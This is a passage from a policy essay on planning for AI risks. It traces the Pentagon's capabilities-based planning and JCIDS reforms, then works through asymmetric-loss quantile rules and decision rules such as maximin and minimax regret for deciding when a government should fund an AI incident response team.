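Pietrucha's example of the Pacific is a good argument against planning for a generic enemy but a weak one against Davis, who wanted planners to vary circumstances such as distance and access to bases. A fighter that works only from Okinawa would do badly in his tests. Pietrucha also wanted the department to study four possible enemies (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), each on its own terms, which is already a range, though a narrower one than Davis had in mind.

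CSIS calls the argument a largely false debate, because nobody now wants to plan against just two enemies with fixed strategies and tactics, and capabilities-based planning needs threat assessments as much as threat-based planning does. CSIS thinks the real disagreement is about how to divide money between weaknesses already evident and needs that might appear in a wider set of futures. This seems to describe Davis's proposal accurately, but Pietrucha was reacting to the wording of the 2001 review, which did play down the enemy's identity.

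Planners could easily make the same mistake with AI. If they list only what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or copying itself, they will miss differences that determine whether a response works. A criminal gang using a model to extort money from a hospital may stop if the hospital pays or the police arrest its members, but neither would stop a model acting with nobody directing it.

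### The homeland security version

The Department of Homeland Security borrowed the method in 2004 to prepare the country for all kinds of disasters. In December 2003 President Bush had ordered the department to set a national preparedness goal, and states would have to plan in line with it to receive federal preparedness money. The department based its work on the 15 planning scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues criticise, 12 of which were about terrorism.

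*Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) reported concern that the scenarios focused far too much on terrorism. They also left out different time frames, including the very long term, and the department had no well-defined way of using the risk of each event to decide where to invest.

State and local governments would do much of the work in a disaster, but they had little say in the plan. The department hired consultants to write large amounts of material, then asked officials to react to it. Many resisted, and some did not understand what the method was for. An AI response team would have the same problem if ministers wrote its plans without the hospitals and AI developers that would carry them out.

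Caudle presented the Defense Department as the model to follow. She wrote that its review boards produced a weighted list of needs, gaps and excesses, and suggested that Homeland Security set up a similar board. Three years later, GAO found that the Pentagon's boards were too small to do that job and that JCIDS, its requirements process, had no method for ranking needs. Caudle had fairly described how the system was supposed to work, which is a reason to be cautious about judging any planning method by its official manual. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also used versions of capabilities-based planning, but Caudle describes how they organised it and does not say whether it improved their forces.

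### Seventeen years of repairs

After the 2008 audit, the department tried repeatedly to fix JCIDS. In June 2011, GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* found that the council still did not rank requirements or look for duplication across proposed programmes. By then, Congress had required the council by law to set priorities.

GAO's *Defense Management* (2012) describes the most promising attempt. With the defence budget under pressure, the council's new chairman limited attendance so that members could speak frankly, and asked the boards for independent assessments of cost and benefit. Officials said the council had already altered at least five classified programmes. They also admitted members had previously paid little attention to money because proposals "were not competing with each other for funding". So JCIDS ran for its first eight years without the economic framework that Davis had included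 in the definition of capabilities-based planning.

The department revised the approval process again in 2018. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) found no reliable data on how many programmes had gone through the revised process or how long the reviews took.

In February 2025, Patt and Greenwalt's *Required to Fail* urged the department to replace JCIDS with experiments and direct funding. According to Defense News' *Burn it down* (2025), they wrote that at least ten reforms had failed and that the department should "burn it down to its smoldering foundations". They also found that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the process. In a later Breaking Defense article (2025), one of them called the separation of needs from resources the worst of JCIDS's six harms.

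### The abolition of JCIDS

On 20 August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to shut down JCIDS within 120 days. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), a version of the order dated 7 November that uses the department's new name, gives the reasons. The leadership wanted to identify the most important needs faster, involve industry earlier, and connect decisions about needs with decisions about money.

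Each service now approves most of its own requirements. The oversight council's main job is to rank the most important operational problems facing the whole force each year. A new board under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chooses from the top-ranked problems and can recommend money for solving them. Starting with the 2027 budget, that money comes from a reserve that budget officials hold back before dividing the rest. A separate engineering office works with companies and the services to test possible solutions.

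Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the department had formally put the new system in place by the end of January 2026. It is too early to tell whether the system produces better forces.

The new system addresses two of GAO's complaints, because it ranks problems and funds solutions to the ones at the top. It could easily worsen another problem GAO found, the services' dominance of JCIDS, because the order gives them more authority over their own purchases. A senior service official told Breaking Defense that the old review was slow but had made sure the services bought things useful to the rest of the force. The official gave the example of the Army buying small drones for the Pacific when commanders there need aircraft with much longer range. Gunzinger, who generally preferred the new system, worried that it had no place for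 the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the defence strategy.

Eric Felt, a former Air Force acquisition official, observed that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS. JCIDS may have held other programmes back, but programmes that win an exemption may also be more urgent or have more powerful supporters, and might have done well anyway.

The process that replaced JCIDS still starts with problems rather than weapons and compares different ways of solving them, as Davis's method does. Abolishing JCIDS did not bring back planning for two specified wars. The officials who abolished it objected mainly that it was slow and separate from the budget.

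### What would go wrong again with AI

The bureaucracy was partly to blame, and the idea was never fully tried, since a system that ignored cost for eight years was not doing what Davis recommended. But after so many failed reforms, some of the difficulty probably lies in the idea itself.

The main weakness is that planning across many futures makes it hard to refuse anything. Planners preparing for one war can reject a weapon that would not help win it. If they consider dozens of wars, a determined sponsor can nearly always find one in which the weapon would be useful. Pietrucha complained that any "widget" with a use under some theoretical conditions counted as a good one. Only a fixed budget forces planners to choose among useful options, and JCIDS widened the range of futures without imposing such a budget.

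A government preparing for AI could quickly repeat this mistake. If ministers asked every department which preparations would help in at least one of the five British scenarios for 2030, they would get a long list and no reason to reject most of it. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot has the same gap because it did not estimate costs. Ministers would do better to set the budget first and then ask each department what it would give up to pay for its proposal.

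The amount of analysis required is also a problem, though a more manageable one. Even Mengesha and colleagues ran out of time for most of their ratings. A small government team would have to use fewer futures and rougher ratings. It should probably accept that rather than ask sponsors to fill the gap with their own assessments.

That temptation would be strong with AI, because developers know the most about their models and employ far more people who can test them. Officials who only read developers' reports would be in much the same position as the Pentagon's twelve-person boards. Officials need enough staff to run some tests themselves and enough access to consider every option. Otherwise they may leave out a useful response for the same reason that the Navy's analysts left out satellites.

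Delay would do even more harm in AI planning than it did in defence. An aircraft that arrives two years late may still be useful for decades, but a team that ministers approve after an 800-day review could be designed for models nobody uses any more.

Some of the Pentagon's problems are much less likely to recur with a response team, which has no ageing fleet to replace and costs a tiny fraction of what a fighter programme does. Departments would still compete over who runs it and who pays, and they could trade support as the vice chiefs did. But the decision is small enough for one minister to make, if that minister also controls the money.

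## How unequal losses move the forecast to plan on

A minister who controls the response team's budget still has to pick a date for the team to be ready. She could use the earliest date by which the AI has a 10% chance of arriving, as a worst-case planner might, but she would need a reason to choose 10% rather than 1% or 30%. The choice depends on how bad it would be to be late compared with being early. Economists call losses asymmetric when an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other.

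### From costs to a date

Suppose the team is ready at date d and the dangerous AI capability arrives at date T. If the capability arrives first, each year without a team causes a loss of L, mostly from damage the team would have prevented. If the team is ready first, each year of waiting costs E, mostly in salaries. Nobody knows T, so the minister looks for the d with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over possible arrival dates, weighted by probability.

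Now suppose she considers postponing the team by one more day. If the AI has already arrived, she pays another day of L. If it hasn't, she saves a day of E. Write F(d) for the probability that the AI arrives before d. Postponing adds F(d) × L to the expected loss, per unit of time, and removes (1 − F(d)) × E. For early dates F(d) is close to zero, so postponing pays. It stops paying when the two amounts are equal:

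F(d) × L = (1 − F(d)) × E, so F(d) = E / (E + L)

The best date to plan on is therefore a quantile of the arrival forecast, meaning the date by which the forecast gives a chosen probability of arrival. If each year late is nine times as bad as each year early, E / (E + L) is one tenth, and the minister should plan on the 10% quantile. If they are equally bad, she should plan on the median. Clive Granger solved this problem for economic forecasts in 1969, and *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) points out that the quantile rule works for a distribution of any shape.

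The most likely date is the best one to plan on only if the losses happen to have the right ratio. Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, is roughly his 27% quantile, so it would be the best date if each year of being late were about 2.7 times as bad as each year of being early. There is no reason to expect that ratio for a response team.

Weather forecasters use a version of the rule that is easier to explain to ministers. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, start with a user who can pay for protection before an event or suffer a larger loss if it happens. The user should pay whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. They then treat the choice of how much protection to buy as a long series of these yes-or-no decisions.

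The government makes one such decision about the response team each year. It should have a team in any year when the chance that dangerous AI has already arrived exceeds the team's annual cost divided by the annual damage it would prevent. If the team costs £10 million a year and would prevent £100 million of damage a year, the threshold is 10%. This matches the 9 to 1 ratio, because a year without a team after dangerous AI arrives loses £90 million (£100 million in damage minus £10 million saved in salaries), while a year with a team before it arrives wastes £10 million.

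In the Forethought essay, Ord compares ministers who choose a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. By the weather forecasters' rule, the mayor should evacuate even though an eruption is unlikely, as long as evacuating would cost less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent in an eruption.

The rule also limits worst-case planning. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but his 10% date is about 2029. A planner who considers being a year late nine times as bad as being a year early should use the 2029 date. A planner who insisted on a 1 in 100,000 quantile would be acting as if being a year late were 99,999 times as bad as being a year early. That might be true of some preparations, but she should have to argue for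 it.

### When developers and critics disagree

In an invented example, developers expect the dangerous capability between 1 and 5 years from now, and critics expect it between 10 and 30 years from now. Each group considers every date in its range equally likely. The minister decides how much weight to give each group and combines their probabilities.

If she gives the developers half the weight and the ratio is 9 to 1, their range of year 1 to year 5 contains 50% of the probability. She needs only 10%, which she reaches a fifth of the way through the range, at year 1.8. If she gives the developers a weight of 20%, she needs half of their range, which takes her to year 3. At a weight of 5%, their range contains only half of the probability she needs. The rest comes from the critics, and she reaches 10% at about year 11.

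The same calculation for other ratios gives these planning dates:

| Weight on developers | Late costs the same as early | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any date from year 5 to 10 | Year 2.6 | Year 1.8 | Year 1.1 |
| 20% | Year 17.5 | Any date from year 5 to 10 | Year 3.0 | Year 1.2 |
| 10% | Year 18.9 | Year 12.2 | Any date from year 5 to 10 | Year 1.4 |
| 5% | Year 19.5 | Year 13.2 | Year 11.1 | Year 1.8 |

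The team takes two years to build, so a planning date before year 2 means ministers approve the team today and accept that it will be slightly late. A date of year 3 gives them one year to decide, and a date of year 11 gives them nine.

At 9 to 1, the best date to plan on jumps when the weight on developers passes 10%. It is year 10.2 at a weight of 9% and year 4.6 at a weight of 11%. The date jumps because nobody expects arrival between years 5 and 10. At a weight of exactly 10%, the cumulative probability of arrival therefore stays at 10% for those five years, and every date in that period has the same expected loss. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) gives the general result that a whole interval of values is equally good where the cumulative distribution is flat at the required level. In this example, the jump always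 comes where the weight on developers equals E / (E + L).

A small error in the weight near the jump adds little to the expected loss, even though an adviser who changed her mind by two percentage points could move the plan by more than five years. If the right weight is 11% and the minister waits until year 10, her expected loss rises by only about half the loss from one early year. If the right weight is 50%, waiting until year 10 instead of aiming for year 1.8 adds as much expected loss as 26 early years. The minister therefore needs to know whether the developers' record justifies a weight well above 10%, but it matters little whether the right weight is 9% or 11%.

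Dates with the same expected loss can still carry very different risks. Years 5 and 10 have the same expected loss at a weight of exactly 10%, but if the developers are right, a team ready in year 5 would be two years late on average and a team ready in year 10 would be seven years late. A minister who particularly dislikes large losses should therefore choose year 5.

With equal weights, the average arrival date in this example is year 11.5, which is a poor date to plan on. There is a 54% chance that the AI will have arrived by then. At 9 to 1, planning on year 11.5 has more than four times the expected loss of planning on year 1.8. Year 11.5 would be the best date only if being ready a year early caused about 16% more loss than being ready a year late.

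### Losses that grow faster than the delay

The quantile rule treats the tenth late year as no worse than the first. If attackers learn from each success, or hospitals come to depend on systems nobody can defend, later years could be much worse. The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for this kind of problem in the 1970s, in work on assessing property for tax. It is called linex loss because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. For a plan that is x years late, with x negative if the plan is early, the loss is

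b × (e^(ax) − ax − 1)

Here b sets the scale and a, which is positive, sets how steeply the loss from being late grows. With a = 0.2, being five years late causes about twice the loss of being five years early. The ratio is about four for ten years and about 16 for twenty. Small errors cause nearly the same loss in either direction.

If the arrival forecast is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the best date has a simple formula. The average of e^(a(d − T)) over the possible arrival dates is e^(a(d − μ) + a²σ²/2), which is a standard property of the normal distribution. The expected loss is therefore

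b × (e^(a(d − μ) + a²σ²/2) − a(d − μ) − 1)

The derivative with respect to d is zero when the exponential term equals 1. Its exponent must then be zero, so d = μ − aσ²/2. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, derives the same adjustment for economic forecasts.

Christoffersen and Diebold write the result as the mean plus aσ²/2 because their loss grows exponentially when the outcome exceeds the forecast. Their version fits a minister who fixes the date and plans for a level of AI capability. If she wants a team that can cope with the models of December 2028, the danger is that those models turn out stronger than she planned for, so she should plan for the average forecast of their capability plus aσ²/2. If she is planning for an arrival date instead, the danger is that the models arrive earlier than she planned for, so she should subtract the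 term from the average forecast date.

In both versions the adjustment depends on the variance, so wider disagreement moves the plan further from the centre. With a = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 5 years, the minister should plan 2.5 years before the average date. Doubling the standard deviation to 10 years quadruples the adjustment to 10 years. Under the quantile rule at 9 to 1, the same change only doubles the adjustment, from 6.4 years to 12.8. If being late does more harm than being early, disagreement among experts is a reason to start earlier, although people often treat it as a reason to wait.

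A department would also be wrong to take ten years off the experts' average date in every case. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a fixed adjustment can do worse than none when uncertainty is low. If the experts came to agree closely, with a standard deviation of 2 years, the right adjustment at a = 0.2 would be less than five months. Keeping the ten-year margin would then produce about 14 times the expected loss of making no adjustment.

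The variance formula assumes a bell curve, but the developers' and critics' combined forecasts do not form one. With equal weights, their combined variance is about 90, about four fifths of which comes from the distance between the two groups, and the formula gives year 2.5. Zellner's general formula, which works for any distribution, gives year 6.0. Under the general formula, the best date also moves smoothly past a weight of 10%, from year 12.0 to 12.6 as the weight on developers falls from 11% to 9%.

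Year 6 falls in the gap where neither group expects the AI to arrive. Planning for such a date can still make sense when being moderately late causes only moderate losses. But the minister has to work out the date from those losses, because averaging the two groups' dates would have given her year 11.5.

### Keeping the forecast separate from the plan

None of these planning dates is a forecast. An adviser can believe that AI will probably arrive in year 20 and recommend having the team ready by year 3 without contradicting herself, as long as she doesn't call year 3 her prediction.

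Requests for "a best guess" make it hard to tell the two apart. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that anyone asking for a single-number forecast should either name the quantity they want, such as the median or the 10% quantile, or say in advance how they will score it. In his simulation of a volatile asset's price, a statistician who knows exactly how the prices are generated forecasts the expected price each day. If forecasts are scored by absolute error, she narrowly loses to a pessimist who gives the same tiny number every day. If they are scored by error relative to the forecast, she loses to an optimist who gives the same large number every day.

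Mixing the two can also lead people to count the same caution twice. Suppose an adviser's forecast is a normal distribution with a median 20 years away and a 10% quantile 10 years away. Because she worries about being late, she tells the minister "10 years". The minister takes that for the median, worries about being late too, and removes another 10 years, so he wants a team today. Each meant to apply a ratio of 9 to 1, but together they chose a date that suits a ratio of about 190 to 1.

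People may be unable to tell later whether the adviser was cautious or just wrong. Zellner's main point is that a rational forecaster with unequal losses will produce biased forecasts, so bias alone does not prove incompetence. He discusses a study in which almost all economic forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated growth. They might have been irrational, unlucky in the period studied, or deliberately shading their numbers, and nobody could tell which from the errors alone.

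With enough past forecasts, an outsider can estimate the loss ratio that would make those forecasts rational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, developed a method for this and applied it to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of G7 budget deficits. They found that allowing for unequal losses could significantly change whether the forecasts were judged rational. In principle, someone could apply the method to AI developers' predictions of smaller milestones. But a developer who regularly predicted dates that were too early might be hoping to attract investors, and an estimated loss ratio would not distinguish that motive from caution about safety.

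A government that published its planning date as a forecast might also influence AI development. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate, which the industry adopted as a shared schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies and investors could treat an official date of 2029 as a schedule too, even if officials had chosen it only to avoid the losses from having teams ready too late. Officials should publish the whole distribution and the losses they assumed, and label the planning date as a decision.

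### Where the assumptions fail

Losses may not be proportional to the delay. If the main danger is one disaster soon after the AI arrives, being a month late is as bad as being ten years late. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of K and the team could prevent it only by being ready beforehand. Postponing the team for a year then adds an expected loss of K times the chance that the AI arrives that year, and saves E if it doesn't. The minister should compare E / K with the yearly chance of arrival, instead of comparing E / (E + L) with the total chance of arrival so far.

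If the disaster would cost as much as running the team for fifty years, she should have the team in place once the yearly chance reaches about 2% and looks likely to stay there. Ord's one in five chance over five years averages about 4% a year, so she should start immediately if she accepts his forecast. In the example with developers and critics, the chance falls to zero for the five years between the two ranges, so the 2% threshold isn't enough and she has to compare the total losses for each start date. The best date is year 1 if the developers deserve more than about 16% of the weight and year 10 if they deserve less, and it is never a date in between.

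The loss from being early may not be proportional either, because the team's knowledge of particular models would go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research that loses value as AI improves. In one version, half the knowledge is still useful after each unit of capability progress, so an eighth is still useful after three units. Research done later, with stronger models, may also be more productive. But waiting leaves no protection against earlier dangers. Among the plans the paper compares, waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and the early knowledge would have lost value. That could be true of the team's training on specific models, and most of that training could wait until nearer the date.

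The rule also assumes that the preparation works. The £100 million in the earlier calculation was the damage the team would prevent, not all the damage AI would do. People who argue that a catastrophe would be enormous sometimes overlook this difference. If the team prevented only half as much, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. With a weight of 20% on the developers, that would move the best date from year 3 to anywhere between years 5 and 10. If the team prevented less than £10 million of damage a year, it would not be worth having at any date, however bad AI became.

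Ministers won't know the loss ratio exactly, but this matters less than it seems when the forecast has a single broad peak. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, calculated the adjustments for a normal distribution. The best plan is 1.3 standard deviations from the average at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 2.3 at 100 to 1, so this tenfold increase in the ratio moves the plan by one standard deviation. If losses grow with the square of the error, the adjustments are smaller, at 0.9 and 1.7. The plan is much more sensitive to the ratio when the forecast has a gap in it. With a 20% weight on the developers' forecast, raising the ratio from slightly below 4 to 1 to slightly above it moves the plan from after year 10 to before year 5.

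If officials think being a year late might be either 4 or 14 times as bad as being a year early, and find both ratios equally plausible, they should use the average, 9, which gives the 10% quantile. Averaging the quantiles for the two ratios would give 13%, which is too late. Even 9 is too low if AI would do more damage by arriving sooner, when hospitals would have had less time to improve their own defences. Early dates should then count for more.

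Finally, the derivation assumes that preparing does not change when the AI arrives. That is reasonable for a response team that would hire a few dozen specialists, but less so for a developer that moves much of its staff and computing power from research to safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory that cuts the research share of its effort from 50% to 25% delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1 months. Arrival takes less than twice as long because the slower laboratory has more computing power when it reaches the later stages. A four-month delay still matters for a preparation that takes a year, so such a developer would have to work out the arrival dates and the plan together.

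### Finding the ratio for a particular preparation

To estimate what it costs an estate agent to value a house wrongly, Cain and Janssen discussed a series of possible errors with one agent at length and fitted curves to the answers. Overestimating the price cost nearly 1.5 times as much as underestimating it by the same amount, whether they assumed losses in proportion to the error or to its square. The agent had to consider houses that would not sell and owners who might sue, and presumably had experience of both.

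Ministers could put similar questions to hospital managers, insurers and security officials. They could ask what losses to expect if the team were one, three or seven years late, and check whether losses grow by the same amount with each year of delay. The cost of having the team too early is easier to estimate. It includes the team's budget and the value of the specialists' other work, which their current employers could help to estimate. To estimate the losses from having it too late, officials need the damage from past attacks on hospitals, an estimate of how many more attacks there would be with capable AI, and exercises in which only some hospitals have the team's help. The exercises would probably be the most useful evidence, since they measure what the team adds.

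Estimates of how bad an AI catastrophe would be are a weaker guide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model of economic growth to estimate how much a well-meaning planner would pay to avoid one, and calls for immediate and substantial increases in spending on safety research. Such a figure can support a large total budget, but it doesn't show how much of the catastrophe a given team or law would prevent, so it can't be used to set the ratio for either.

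A low estimate of the danger does not by itself rule out preparing for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence that people could lose control of AI systems that act on their own, and finds the scenarios only weakly plausible. It still concludes that governance cannot rest on probabilities alone, because the possible losses are so unequal. It also notes that regulators have limited resources and several AI risks to cover, and recommends better measurement to reduce both overreaction and inaction. A critic who accepts that review could oppose an expensive preparation and support a cheap one without contradiction.

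The ratio differs between preparations mainly because some do more harm than others if they come too early. Keeping a list of emergency contacts at each developer costs almost nothing, so its ratio might be 99 to 1. The response team's might be 9 to 1. A strict licensing law would burden startups and useful research for every year it came too early, and could be amended fairly quickly if it came too late, so its ratio might be closer to 1 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a minister who accepted them and gave the developers a weight of 20% would use the same forecast to conclude that she wanted the contacts by year 1.2, the team by year 3 and the law by year 17.5.

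Evidence cannot fully determine the ratio between the cost of being late and the cost of being early, because the ratio depends partly on a judgement about what matters. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. A hospital patient might weigh them differently too. But officials who write down separate figures for the cost of being early, the cost of being late and the probability of arrival can find out which one they disagree about. If two advisers share a forecast but want the licensing law to take effect at dates fifteen years apart, another forecast will not resolve their disagreement.

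## Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

The quantile rule needs a probability of arrival, and advisers who disagree about AI may never agree on one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a probability, but none is generally accepted. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), an essay on American regulation, concludes that decision science still has no agreed way to analyse uncertain catastrophes.

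An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose ministers have three plans for dealing with serious AI incidents, with costs and harms measured in units of perhaps £10 million. The minimal plan is a list of emergency contacts at the developers and costs 1. The staged plan adds a small core team with legal powers and costs 4. The full plan builds a large team at once, with backup systems for hospitals, and costs 30. If AI progress is slow, there are no serious incidents and ministers lose only what they spent. If it is fast, incidents do harm worth 100 under the minimal plan, 35 under the staged plan and 5 under the full plan, in addition to what the plan costs.

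| Plan | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if progress is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 101 | 66 |
| Staged | 4 | 39 | 4 |
| Full | 30 | 35 | 29 |

Ministers who think slow progress is more likely, and plan only for that, would choose the minimal plan. They would lose 101 if they were wrong.

### Four rules

Maximin chooses the plan whose worst loss is smallest, which here is the full plan, since it never loses more than 35. (The name comes from problems stated in gains, where the rule maximises the minimum gain.) *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought the rule generally reasonable for an experimenter with no known probabilities to start from.

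Minimax regret, a rule credited to Leonard Savage's 1954 book, compares each plan's loss with the lowest loss possible in each future, then picks the plan whose largest gap is smallest. The lowest possible loss is 1 if progress is slow and 35 if it is fast. The minimal plan could leave ministers 66 worse off than they needed to be, and the full plan 29. The staged plan is never more than 4 worse than the best plan, so the rule picks it.

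The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism. Ministers choose a number α between 0 and 1, multiply each plan's worst loss by α and its best loss by 1 − α, add the two, and choose the plan with the lowest total. Setting α to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 gives maximax, the rule of choosing the plan with the best possible outcome, here the minimal plan. Any α from about 0.05 to 0.87 gives the staged plan. But α measures how pessimistic ministers are, so no test of an AI model could show that they had chosen the wrong value or settle a disagreement between them about it.

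Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but can't narrow them to one. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. Correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would both need to have less than an even chance in the second urn.

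Gilboa and Schmeidler explain it by supposing that people hold a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its worst expected result. Someone who thinks the second urn has between 30 and 70 black balls would value a bet on either colour at $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. They prove that anyone whose choices meet five conditions behaves as if she followed this rule with some set of probabilities. Four of the conditions are fairly close to those of the standard theory. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an exactly even chance of winning, no matter what the second urn contains.

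The theorem doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set. Ministers could use the range of their advisers' forecasts. If the advisers put the chance of fast progress between 2% and 40%, every plan's expected loss is highest at 40%. Those losses are 41, 18 and 32, so ministers would choose the staged plan. But only the most alarmed adviser's forecast affects the result. Adding one adviser who says 90% would change the choice to the full plan, so ministers would still have to decide whose forecast was credible.

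### Agreeing on a plan while disagreeing on the forecast

Ministers may not need any of these rules if every credible forecast supports the same plan. Write p for the chance of fast progress. The expected losses are:

- Minimal: 1 + 100p
- Staged: 4 + 35p
- Full: 30 + 5p

The staged plan beats the minimal one when 65p is more than 3, which means p is above about 5%. It beats the full plan when 30p is less than 26, which means p is below about 87%. A critic who puts p at 6% and a developer who puts it at 80% should therefore both support the staged plan.

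Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this kind of situation bounded uncertainty, because people know the range but not where the true value falls within it. He imagines a cybersecurity regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they can't assign probabilities within that range.

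Savage also described a rule for groups that agree on the losses but not on the probabilities. Each member uses her own forecast to work out how much worse each plan is than her favourite. The group then picks the plan for which the largest difference reported by any member is smallest. Suppose one adviser says 1% and another says 50%. The first prefers the minimal plan and thinks the staged one is worse by about 2.4, while the second prefers the staged plan and thinks the minimal one is worse by 29.5. The group should choose the staged plan, which the first adviser would probably accept. Savage remarked that the rule is undemocratic because it ignores how many people hold each view, so the group would choose the same plan if ninety-nine advisers said 1% and one said 50%.

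The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues pointed to a similar kind of agreement on AI, though on thin evidence.

### When the harms are a hundred times larger

The agreement in the example depends on the size of the harms. If fast progress did a hundred times as much harm under each plan, and the plans cost the same as before, the loss from fast progress would be 10,001 under the minimal plan, 3,504 under the staged plan and 530 under the full plan.

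| How ministers choose | Original harms | Harms 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only for slow progress | Minimal | Minimal |
| Maximin | Full | Full |
| Minimax regret | Staged | Full |
| Expected loss, 0.5% chance of fast progress | Minimal | Staged |
| Expected loss, 1% chance | Minimal | Full |
| Expected loss, 10% chance | Staged | Full |

The full plan now has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of fast progress is above about 0.9%. The critic at 6% and the developer at 80% still agree on a plan, but it costs more than seven times as much as the one they agreed on before. Two critics who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% now prefer different plans, even though both think fast progress is unlikely.

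A minister using minimax regret would switch to the full plan long before the harms reach this level, at about 1.8 times the original figures, because the staged plan could then leave ministers more than 29 worse off than the full one. A minister who gave fast progress a 10% chance and minimised expected loss would keep the staged plan until the harms were almost nine times as large. Using minimax regret therefore requires a fairly accurate estimate of the harm, which may be no easier to get than an agreed probability.

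### Catastrophic precaution

The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. In the original table, the full plan saves 4 compared with the staged plan if progress is fast and wastes 26 if it is slow, yet a planner using maximin would choose the full plan even if the chance of fast progress were one in a million.

Defenders of the rule reply that they mean it only for special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls, as quoted by Sunstein, thought maximin made most sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have outcomes she could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. He imagined a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the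 wrist. Without probabilities, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the bullet. Gardiner added that the danger must be realistic, so planners must still decide which forecasts are credible.

Sunstein considers a similar principle for catastrophes in general, with AI as one possible case. Under it, governments would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks even if nobody could say how likely they were. But he doubts that Rawls's second condition often holds in practice. Hardly anyone needs a theory to justify a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice, and when the sacrifice is large, people care a great deal about what they give up. Eliminating every worst case from AI would mean losing large gains in health, safety and money.

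Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken because it assumes that probabilities are available. Milton Friedman held that they always are, since we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strange noises, but this would not mean that the dogs knew the odds. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare. If regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the objection that maximin is too cautious regains some force.

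His own test is to compare how much the safer option improves the worst case with how much it gives up. Ministers can find both figures in the tables. With the original harms, the full plan improves on the staged plan's worst case by 4 but gives up 26 if progress is slow, so maximin is a poor guide. With the larger harms, it improves the worst case by 2,974 and still gives up 26 if progress is slow, so a minister would need to be very confident of slow progress to reject it.

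That works for one danger at a time. Sunstein also imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it paid to eliminate each catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the lesser disasters that were very likely to happen. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) had called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in some conditions. The 2024 essay ends more favourably to precaution. If the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and if they turn out to be excessive, "so be it". That may not satisfy a health minister who also has to pay for protection against many other dangers.

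### How an extra option changes the least regretted plan

A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the original plans ranks highest, even if the new option doesn't rank first. Suppose an official proposes spending the money to put AI into every hospital as quickly as possible, with no extra safeguards. This would gain 70 if progress were slow and lose 200 if it were fast.

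The best result under slow progress is now a gain of 70, so in that future the minimal plan has a regret of 71, the staged plan 74 and the full plan 100. The new plan has a regret of 165 under fast progress. The minimal plan now has the smallest maximum regret of the four, at 71, so ministers who had chosen the staged plan would switch to it. An official who wanted to block the team could exploit this by proposing a plan he knew would lose.

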